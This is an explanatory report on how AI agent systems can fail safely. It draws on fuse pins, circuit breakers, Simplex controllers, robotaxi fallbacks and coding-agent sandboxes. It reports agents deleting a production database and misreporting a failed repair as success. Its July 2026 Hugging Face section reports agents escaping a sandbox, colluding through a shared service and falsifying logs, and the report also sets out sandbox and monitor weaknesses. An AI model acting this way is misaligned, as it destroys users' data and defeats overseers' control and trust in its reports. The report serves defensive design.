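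The flight recorder showed no unusual load before the engine came off. The Board concluded that a fuse pin had probably cracked from fatigue and then failed in normal flight. This is an inference, because nobody found that pin. Investigators did recover the pin next to it, which had a fatigue crack up to 4 millimeters deep around half of its inner circumference. This is the ageing weak part in the table above. The pin broke before the wing did, but there was no unusual load to protect the wing from, and the false trip killed people.

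When the pins were new, the load at which they would break was known. *Boeing 747-200F*, a study of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how a manufacturer can test each batch of metal, adjust the final machining to match, and break sample pins to confirm their strength. Designers gave this version of the pin a bottle-shaped hollow center so that it would break in the right place, but the machined shape also helped fatigue cracks start.

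The pylon had five attachments to the wing, and the designers intended it to survive the failure of any one. Boeing's analysis after the accident found that more than one attachment must have been below strength for the pylon to come off. The neighboring pins had the same design and the same history of loads, so their strengths were not independent.

Inspection was supposed to catch the cracks. The FAA had required regular checks since 1979, and from 1982 it let airlines stop the checks if they fitted a newer pin. This aircraft was one of a small number still flying with the older pin. Its last inspection was 257 flights before the accident. Boeing calculated that the crack was already big enough to detect by then, but El Al disputed this, and the Board reached no firm conclusion. The newer pins were cracking too, and 14 cases in the same position on the pylon had been reported by September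 1992.

Boeing had also assumed that a released engine would fall clear or pass over the wing, because engines had come off its earlier 707 without serious damage. It never ran structural tests on the 747 pylon. Its simulations after the accident showed that the inner engine would hit the outer one in most possible sequences of pin failure.

The crew could not see any of this from the cockpit. They reported an engine fire, possibly because severed detector wires had set off a false warning. People on yachts below saw that engines were missing and told the rescue center, but the news never reached the controllers handling the flight. The Board doubted that this information would have changed the outcome.

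After the accident, the FAA gave airlines 30 days to replace the old pins. Boeing then redesigned the pylon so that it stays attached in flight even if one fastening fails completely. The new pins should break only when the aircraft hits the ground.

### Four requirements and their software counterparts

The ordering formula would not have predicted any of these events, because the cheap part did fail first at Silver Lake and on Flight 1862, and Oroville's emergency spillway opened at the level its designers chose. The three cases support four further requirements:

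1. **A known trip point.** Designers should know when the part will fail, in its present condition and under the rules that operators actually follow.
2. **A route that can carry what is released.** This includes a small release, and a release on an ordinary day when nothing was wrong.
3. **Independence.** The route should not share a weakness with the part it protects or damage that part when it opens, and backup parts should not share a defect.
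4. **Inspection and replacement.** Someone has to find a worn part and take it out of service, even if it has not failed yet.

The trip point is the hardest of these to reproduce in software. Some loads on an agent system can be measured, such as money spent, rows deleted or requests per minute, and a spending cap works much like a fuse. But harm does not rise steadily with any of these quantities. At PocketOS, the car rental software company, a single ordinary-looking request deleted the production database. An attacker can also deliberately stay under a limit, for example by splitting one forbidden payment of $5,000 into eleven payments of less than $500. When the harm depends on what an action means, the trip point is a rule or another model's judgment. The action can't be placed on a scale of load, so μw and σw do not exist, and a team has to measure directly what share of bad actions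 the check catches.

Software can control the order of events better than a mechanical part can. A scaffold can hold a tool call until a check has approved it, which makes the order certain for every call that goes through the scaffold, while a shear pin can only make the order likely. A monitor that watches while the agent works has no such certainty. It has to stop the agent before the damage is done, just as the weapon's weak link has to fail before the strong link does. Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2018), in a follow-up to the 2013 report, add links that reach a warning state and fail only after a delay. An alarm that takes ten seconds to stop an agent has the same problem, and would have been too late to prevent the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

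For an agent, the route is often a person with limited attention who reviews what the scaffold has blocked. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day with 13 checked actions each. At the 0.4% rate of false blocks in Anthropic's first published tests, reviewers would get about 52 unnecessary questions a day. If the checker broke and blocked everything, they could get up to 13,000. A company that has seen only the usual volume does not know whether its route would work in that case, just as it does not know whether a backup works if nobody has restored it at full size. The requirement also applies to the "spillway" motivations that some researchers propose training into models, which the section "Can an agent be given a better option than pressing on?" covers.

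The independence requirement applies directly to AI agents, and the PocketOS backups would have met it if they had been stored separately under a separate credential. Independence is harder to achieve when one model checks another. Correlated strengths helped the shear pin, but a checker whose mistakes correlate with the agent's will tend to approve the agent's errors. An agent may also be able to edit or avoid its own safeguards, which a snow blower cannot do.

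Inspection should be easier in software than in an aircraft. Testing a pin to its breaking point destroys it, so a manufacturer can test only samples, while a team can trigger the same software check thousands of times. The 67 checks that Wu found running empty commands for months suggest that some teams don't test their checks this way. A new tool, a renamed command or an updated model can change when a check actually trips, even if nobody has edited the check, so teams need to repeat the tests after each such change.

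Restoring a failed part is also easier in software, and this can be a problem. Someone has to replace a blown fuse or a broken weak link, but a software circuit breaker, which the next section explains, can reset itself, and an agent that meets a refusal can try again. If a breaker trips to prevent a consequential action, a person should have to reset it.

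## How can a system fall back to a reduced but safe service?

Graceful degradation means that a system that loses one of its parts keeps providing a reduced but safe service. If a shopping site's recommendation program stops working, for example, customers can still search and pay. A blown fuse, by contrast, stops everything on its circuit. Both the reduced service and the switch to it must be safe in the conditions at the time.

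### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker is a small program that sits between a caller and a service the caller depends on, for example between an agent's scaffold and a payment system. It has three states. Two of them have names taken from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed.

- **Closed:** the breaker passes every call through and counts the failures.
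- **Open:** once failures reach a set limit, the breaker stops passing calls on. Callers immediately get an error or a substitute answer.
- **Half-open:** after a cool-down period, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

The main purpose of a circuit breaker is to stop callers from overwhelming a service that is already in trouble. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, points out that overload often triggers retries, which tend to make the overload worse. If a caller tries each request up to three times and each attempt fails with probability *q*, it makes 1 + *q* + *q*² calls per request on average. Retries add about 1% to the load when 1% of calls fail, but raise it to 2.7 times normal when 90% fail. An open breaker removes that load and gives the service time to recover.

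The failure limit at which a breaker opens needs to be chosen carefully. For agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, suggests opening the breaker when half of all calls fail within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row. Other designs open after a fixed number of failures. Suppose a database is spread over ten machines, one of them dies, and 100 requests arrive each second. About ten requests fail per second, so a breaker that opens after five failures would open in half a second and block the 90% of requests that would have worked. A breaker set at 50% would never open, and callers would keep sending requests to the dead machine. Giving each machine its own breaker avoids both problems.

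A breaker that counts errors does not protect against a harmful call that succeeds. The request that deleted PocketOS's production database worked the first time, so such a breaker would have recorded it as a success.

### The Simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes Simplex, a design for machines whose best controller is too complicated to verify. That controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler, verified one on standby. A switch hands control to the simpler controller while it can still keep the machine safe. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

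The switch has to know from which states the simple controller can recover. Take a car driving towards a wall at speed *v*, with distance *d* left. The simple controller only brakes, at deceleration *a*, so it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. But the switch checks the car only every *T* seconds, and between checks the complex controller might accelerate at up to *b*. The switch can safely leave the complex controller in charge until the next check only if

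*vT* + ½*bT*² + (*v* + *bT*)²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it would have reached. At 10 meters per second, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, braking alone takes 10 meters. The switch has to act 11.6 meters from the wall with ten checks a second, or 28.4 meters away with only one. If it waits until 9 meters, the car hits the wall at about 3 meters per second, even with the brakes working perfectly.

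For more complicated machines, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which calculates a number from the machine's state. This number always falls while the simple controller is running. Engineers look for a threshold below which every state is safe. If the simple controller takes over while the number is below that threshold, the number stays below it and the machine stays safe.

This guarantee holds no matter why the complex controller makes a mistake, which makes Simplex attractive for language models. But the car approaches the wall gradually, while an agent can go from a fully recoverable state to an unrecoverable one in one tool call, so the switch has to check each proposed action before the scaffold runs it.

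The calculation can also be wrong if the engineers' model of the machine is wrong. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a 2008 electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, that released helium into the tunnel much faster than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, has a protection system that is separate from its routine controls and can override them to put the equipment into a safe state. Sakharov argues that the transitions between states have to be safe, as well as the states themselves.

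### The Cruise crash, 2023

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over and stopping. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk isn't necessarily as low as possible.

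On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Koopman reconstructs what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
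| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and starts to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet |

The investigators found no hardware or software fault. The car stopped, and a twentieth of a second later a routine meant to make it safer moved it again. The software had mistaken the collision for a minor side impact, for which that routine was suitable. A fallback triggered by a problem often has to rely on sensors and software that are also going wrong. Here the pedestrian was too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect her properly. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognize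 them.

A separate check, wheel-slip detection, did limit the harm. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check responded to how the wheels were moving, so it worked even though the software's model of the crash was wrong.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help before moving after a collision. He suspects that Cruise's designers had its cars move quickly because the public had criticized them earlier for stopping and blocking traffic. If so, the designers reduced the harm from blocking traffic but made the harm from moving too soon after a collision much worse.

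The failure was also harder to observe than one would expect from the fast remote connection. The assistants saw and heard the collision almost at once, but Cruise first classed it as minor, and its crisis team only established at 3:45 the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to Cruise's summary of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, staff played or tried to play the full video for officials but did not point out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Koopman advises assuming that the reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, which makes their unfavorable details more credible.

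### Waymo cars in a power cut, 2025

A fallback that waits for remote help can also fail. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait until they get an answer.

This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company suspended rides at 5:55 p.m.

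Waymo warns that the total of 1,593 stops includes some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes the same event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this confuses stops with cars, because only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area. The total also doesn't measure how often the cars failed at dark signals. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

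The effects on other people are clearer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car blocked it, and a fire engine delayed on its way to an active fire. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency says its records undercount the problems because staff were busy with the emergency. It also admits that it can't fully separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the power cut.

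A queue can grow this quickly even when the team has spare capacity on a normal day. Suppose 800 cars each need help once an hour, and 20 assistants can each answer 60 requests an hour. The team can answer 1,200 requests an hour and gets only 800, so cars rarely wait long. Then the power fails, and each moving car needs help four times an hour. The queue grows until only 300 cars are still moving, because 300 cars generate the 1,200 requests an hour that the team can answer. The other 500 are stuck waiting for about 25 minutes each. These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars. People who review an agent's requests can fall behind in the same way, as discussed in "Can an agent be given a better option than pressing on?"

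Waymo told city supervisors that the same surge in requests had delayed both the hotline the city used to report stuck cars and the cars' own requests for help. The independence requirement from the previous section therefore applies to people as well as to materials such as rock and steel.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car arguably should not count as fully able to handle its own failures if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants released them mattered. Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and that a sudden rise in requests triggers an alert.

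### Freeway restrictions, November 2026

The most recent Waymo failures involved cars that kept going when they should have stopped. On November 5, 2026, three cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

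The published reasons concern recognizing that normal driving is no longer safe, which has to happen before a car can decide to pull over. They don't mention a failed attempt to pull over. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 cars in June over similar incidents. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice, which attributes those incidents partly to the software failing to recognize construction zones and partly to it "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, avoiding one hazard took the car into another. Waymo's fixes evidently weren't enough, since KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the November incidents followed the restrictions and corrections made after May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a further recall in November covered all 4,488 of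 Waymo's driverless vehicles.

Waymo's freeway ban is graceful degradation applied to a whole fleet. The company stopped freeway trips in every city where it offered them but kept running on ordinary streets. Only five of its 13 service areas had freeway trips, so most were unaffected (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). An agent's operator could similarly withdraw one tool after an incident and leave the others available. Both measures depend on someone noticing the first few failures while they are still harmless.

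### Planning for surprises

Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how organizations cope with the unexpected, would object that a planned fallback covers only failures that somebody foresaw. David Woods, one of the field's founders, uses the term *graceful extensibility* for a system's ability to stretch when events push it past the limits its designers planned for. In *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018), he argues that every part of a system has a limited capacity to adapt. As one part approaches its limit, its neighbors must be able and willing to lend it some of their capacity.

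Woods and Matthieu Branlat had earlier described three common ways that adaptive systems fail. Problems pile up faster than people can respond, parts of the system work against each other, or people keep using methods that suited past conditions. Waymo's response to the San Francisco power cut fits all three. The remote team fell behind, and cars blocked other cars. Waymo also says it set its rules for confirmation requests during early deployment and is now changing them to suit its current scale.

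Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain several hidden faults and run partly broken most of the time. They keep working because they have redundancy and because people continually adjust to problems. A team that has never dealt with a failure will therefore be bad at dealing with one, however good its plan.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next with little slack between them. Adding safety devices can make this worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow observes that people in loosely coupled systems can improvise a recovery, while designers of tightly coupled systems must build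 in slack beforehand.

This last point limits how useful Woods and Cook's work is for agents, because nobody can improvise during a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS. A designer who wants people to adapt has to give them time, for example by having the hosting company hold every deletion for a day. The resilience engineers' case is also hard to test. It explains past failures well, but a team can't use it to work out how much spare capacity to pay for.

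### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Amazon's engineers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of failure. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks. A 2019 post of the same title on Gabrielson's own blog, A Nickel's Worth, traces the argument to an internal Amazon document from 2006.

Gabrielson's main example is an outage around 2001. Amazon had started showing shipping speeds next to products. The data came from a supply chain database that was too slow to query for every web page, so engineers put a cache, a store of recent results, on each web server. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

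This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. Like Oroville's emergency spillway, the fallback failed the first time it had to carry a real load. The failure took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

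A fallback is worth having if it reduces the expected harm. Suppose it works with probability *s* when needed, and that a failed fallback does *m* times as much harm as having none. If a successful fallback does almost no harm, having one reduces the expected harm only when (1 − *s*)*m* is less than 1. A fallback that works nine times out of ten is therefore worth having unless its failures are more than ten times as bad as the original problem. Losing the website and every warehouse was surely more than ten times as bad as losing the shipping speeds, so even a fallback that reliable would not have been worth having in that case.

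Teams rarely know *s*, because they rarely use the fallback. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, a team needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. At one use a month, that takes 25 years. Trials run when load is light may also show little about how the fallback behaves during a major failure. Gabrielson notes that simulating the failure of a single cache would not have revealed the problem, which occurred only when many caches failed together.

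Amazon prefers four alternatives:

1. **Improve the main route.** Engineers spend the effort on making the normal system more reliable.
2. **Return an error.** The program that made the request decides what to do, for instance whether to try again later.
3. **Send data in advance.** Amazon's cloud servers receive their access credentials hours before they need them, so a short break in delivery does no harm.
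4. **Use both routes all the time.** If a service constantly draws on two sources, engineers find out quickly when one breaks. Gabrielson calls this failover.

Where a fallback really is essential, Gabrielson says, teams should exercise it as often as possible in production.

AWS's own advice for agents seems to contradict this. Its guide recommends chains of fallbacks, in which an agent that loses a tool tries a similar one, then offers a reduced service, and finally hands the task to a person. If the usual model is unavailable, the system switches to another. The guide warns against untested fallbacks and recommends quarterly exercises outside production, but quarterly testing falls far short of what Gabrielson asks for.

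Gabrielson defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result, which removes part of the conflict. Switching to another model fits that definition, but refusing to act does not. Most of his objections don't apply to a refusal, because it adds little load and needs no second system. They apply more to an agent that keeps working with substitute parts. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers*, for example, suggests that an agent that loses its long-term memory could continue with only the current session. If that memory held a user's instruction to leave the production database alone, the reduced service is more dangerous than the full one. An agent running on substitutes should also have fewer permissions, which the section "Which actions should an agent need permission for?" covers.

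### Evidence from 150 incidents

A system can stop or switch over only if something detects the failure. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, examined 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a program that searches documents and a model that writes answers from them. Of these, 97 came from public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' internal reports. Crashes took an average of 12 minutes to detect, while silent failures, about half of the incidents, took an average of 4.2 days.

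The true average for silent failures is probably longer, because the study could not include those that nobody noticed. Even the silent failures that people found lasted for days. In one, a scheduled job changed the model that indexed a company's documents but not the matching model that processed users' questions. The system then retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

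Paul and Nandy also tested several safeguards by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. They built a system with six components, including a retriever, a language model and a program that runs tools. They designed 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had identified in the incidents, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | Without it | With it | Change |
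| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | Stop calls to a failing component | Failure reaches 3.8 components | 0.4 components | −89% |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and usage limits | 78% of simultaneous requests affected | 28% | −64% |

These effects are large, but they come from a single test system. Production systems may have 20 or more components, or people in the loop, and the researchers present the figures as an indication of usefulness, not a guarantee. The safeguards were also tested only on the kinds of faults they were meant to address, so the experiment can't show how they would handle the kind of surprise that concerns Woods.

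Systems with three or more safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, 71% less than the 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. This comparison is weaker than those for circuit breakers and isolation, which test the same system with and without each safeguard and so don't depend on the basic monitoring baseline. Many real teams already retry failed calls after increasing delays, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they did not compare against this.

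An ordinary breaker would miss many of these failures, because a component that returns a bad answer usually reports success. Paul and Nandy recommend breakers that also track output quality, such as the relevance of retrieved documents. They also tested quality gates, which check one component's output before the next component uses it. The gates caught 73% of silent failures and added a median of 0.12 seconds per request. Where speed matters, they suggest running the gates in the background and making only high-stakes outputs wait for them. An agent's payments and deletions count as high-stakes.

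## What does a sandbox contain, and what does it let through?

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes an agent can reach. For example, a sandboxed coding agent might be able to change files only in one project folder. A harmful command that stays within these limits still runs. If the sandbox contains the password to a production database and allows connections to that database, the agent can delete the database without breaking any limit.

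### How the layers work

The operating system usually enforces the sandbox's limits. A scaffold could instead check each command and block the dangerous ones, but NVIDIA points out that the scaffold can't monitor or control what happens once a command starts another program. This kind of filter would also have missed the Prisma reset described earlier.

File limits are the simplest layer. The operating system blocks writes outside the folders the user has chosen. Some files inside those folders also need protection. A scaffold may load its own settings from the project folder, and a command that edits those settings might give itself more access. Anthropic's Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing these files.

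Process isolation separates the agent's programs from the rest of the machine. The lightest form applies the operating system's rules to one command and everything it starts. A container gives programs their own view of the files and network, but they share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let them out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) explains that Cursor rejected virtual machines on the Mac because they start too slowly and use too much memory.

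A common design removes the agent's direct network connection and leaves only a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against an allow-list. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not read encrypted traffic, so stolen data could leave through an allowed site that accepts uploads, such as GitHub. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file and network limits only work together. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to regain network access.

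A credential is safest outside the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent holds a substitute credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted branch and then attaches the real credential, so the agent can use the access without being able to copy that credential.

McKerchar warns in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, that a sandbox does not protect against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. McKerchar's stricter alternative is a separate program that holds the credential and lets the agent perform only a fixed set of operations. At PocketOS, such a program, limited to adding and removing web domains, could not have deleted the storage volume.

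### Sandboxes in current coding agents

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* and documentation from Anthropic and GitHub describe the limits their products start with.

| Product | Where commands can write | Network | What the limits don't cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (local) | Project folder and a temporary folder | No sites until approved | Built-in file and web tools, local tool servers, commands the user excludes |
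| Codex (local) | Workspace, apart from a few protected folders | Off | Commands approved to run outside, full-access mode |
| Codex (cloud) | Its own container | Off after setup | Internet access that the user enables |
| Cursor 2.0 | Workspace and a temporary folder | Off | Commands the user approves, models that don't support the sandbox |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A machine run by GitHub | Allow-list, including sites for downloading software | Tool servers, setup steps |

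As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, while the limits in Codex and Copilot apply from the start. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code and Cursor can read most files on the computer by default, including credential files the user has not specifically protected. Codex's cloud version avoids part of this problem by removing the secrets used during setup before the agent starts work.

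A sandbox can also fail to start. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without one, although a setting makes it exit instead. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that agent sandboxes inside containers may silently fall back to running commands unsandboxed. A user who believes the sandbox is on might then approve commands they would otherwise have read carefully.

The main benefit vendors have measured is fewer interruptions. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, and Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Fewer interruptions matter for safety because people who face constant prompts stop reading them, as the next section discusses. But neither figure measures how much damage the sandboxes prevented.

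### The database repair in a sandbox

If the agent in the hypothetical repair from the first section had been in a sandbox, with the production credential in its project folder and the production database's address on its allow-list, it could still have read the credential, connected to the database and dropped the table. The sandbox would have protected the developer's laptop, which the repair didn't put at risk.

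A developer might put the production address on the allow-list without meaning to. The same company often hosts both test and production systems, and a list of site names allows every request to a listed site. If the PocketOS agent needed to reach Railway for its work on the staging copy, an allow-list would also have let through the request that deleted the production volume.

Claude Code's sandbox can have the opposite problem of being too strict for the task. Most database drivers, the programs that connect to a database, ignore the proxy and so can't connect even to an allowed address. This keeps the agent out of the test database as well as production. Anthropic suggests running the necessary script outside the sandbox and having the user approve each run. The script then has the user's full access, and the agent can edit the script if it is in the project folder. The sandbox's strictness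 can therefore lead the developer to exempt the most dangerous step from it.

Removing the production credential and the route to production protects the table. But the agent still has a repair to finish, and its next step depends partly on how the system responds to the blocked connection.

| Response | What the agent gets | What it can do next | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
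| Bare error | "Network is unreachable" | Try again or guess the cause | It looks for another way in, or reports an outage that isn't happening |
| Structured refusal | The blocked address, the reason and an alternative | Ask for a new test password | It gives up on a task it could have finished |
| Disposable copy | A working connection to a copy | Finish the repair | A reviewer approves a bad change |

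### Bare errors and structured refusals

A bare error gives the agent little information, but an empty result can be worse. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites earlier research showing that agents treat an empty result as data, and that an explicit error flag stopped them from making up answers when a tool failed.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents run into limits they haven't been told about. They ran 12 current models on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, with and without restrictions. Under the strictest policy, the agent had no administrator rights, could write only to a small set of folders and could reach only listed sites. It learned of a limit only when a command failed with an ordinary system error.

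Every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. Most of the extra failures were timeouts and wrong solutions, so agents tended to keep going when they could have stopped early and reported the obstacle.

Better error messages would not have recovered all of this loss, because seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Those tasks could account for up to 8 points of each model's drop. The size of the drop also depends on which restriction a team adds. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points in total, about 15 of them from removing administrator rights alone.

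A structured refusal tells the agent what the system blocked, why, and what the agent could do instead. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example for a blocked email. The refusal explains that the email would have sent out sensitive data under the influence of an untrusted source, and tells the agent not to email external addresses. In the database repair, a refusal might explain that the address belongs to production and that the agent should ask the user for a new test password.

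Cursor's engineers found that agents kept retrying the same blocked command. They changed the output to name the sandbox limit responsible and, in some cases, to suggest asking for permission. Betts and colleagues report that agents then recovered much better, but they give no figures. Two experiments do:

- *MetaPermit* (2026) tested 70 cases in which an attacker tried to misuse the agent. After a refusal, the agent still completed the user's task 50% of the time with an explanation and 32.5% of the time with a generic denial. No attack succeeded with either message.
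- Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested five small and medium-sized models on customer-service tasks. Adding the violated rule and a hint cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, and it fell for the largest model.

Explanations therefore seem to reduce repeated attempts more reliably than they improve results, and they can make results worse. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compared guided and neutral messages after tool failures. With the guided message, GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, did better in 1 pair of runs, worse in 15 and the same in 88. In all 15 of the worse runs, the agent still had tools available but made no further calls. The message included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step stayed blocked, which may be why the agent stopped. Stopping counts as a failure in a benchmark,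 but it is a good result if the agent could only continue by using the production database.

The user also needs to know when the sandbox blocks a request, because the agent may leave this out of its report. When the firewall blocks a request from GitHub's Copilot agent, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page where the team reviews the proposed code. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that made the request, so reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's account.

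### Disposable copies

A disposable copy lets the agent finish its work without touching the original. Copying a whole database for each attempt would take too many resources, so engineers use copy-on-write, which shares the unchanged data and stores only the differences. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) describes a version that splits each table into a base table, which holds the production data, and a changes table, which collects what the agent writes. The agent works with a merged view of the two, so it sees its own changes while the production data stays as it was.

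This version redirects only row changes, so it would not suit a repair that drops a whole table. That repair needs a branch, which is a copy-on-write version of the entire database. The scaffold gives the agent the branch's address and a password that works nowhere else. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake as before, dropping the table, rebuilding it empty and reporting success. A reviewer who compares the branch with the original sees that every row in one table is missing, and can reject the change in a few minutes, before the failure reaches a customer.

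Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. *BranchBench* (2026) found that even a single agent's workload pushed existing branching databases to their limits, so the computing resources that copies need could become a problem.

A sandbox may need to branch the running program as well as the database. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), an agent tries out several database structures from a running Python program. If the system branches only the database, the program continues with outdated information about the database's structure. If it branches only the program, changes from different experiments mix in one database. The system therefore has to branch both at the same moment.

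A copy also doesn't prevent leaks. A branch of a production database contains real customers' data, so the agent still needs network limits. An email that the agent sends while working on a copy still reaches a real person. Customers may also place orders while the agent is working, so the reviewer can't replace the original database with the branch without losing those orders. "Which agent actions can be undone?" covers how to restore the earlier state if a bad change gets through review.

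### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but that the agents combined weaknesses nobody had known about.

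The sandboxes were also less separate than they appeared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through a service their sandboxes shared, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This is the independence problem from the section on sacrificial parts, since a weak point in the shared service affected every sandbox that relied on it. OpenAI is now building its network controls so that breaching one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

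Detection was slow. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI's own alert came three days later. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that activity was.

OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for the review. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

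METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A log is weak evidence if the agent can alter it, so a controlled failure path needs a record kept outside the sandbox. METR's findings are limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and did not check OpenAI's published account.

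Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. One reason is that many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

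## Which actions should an agent need permission for?

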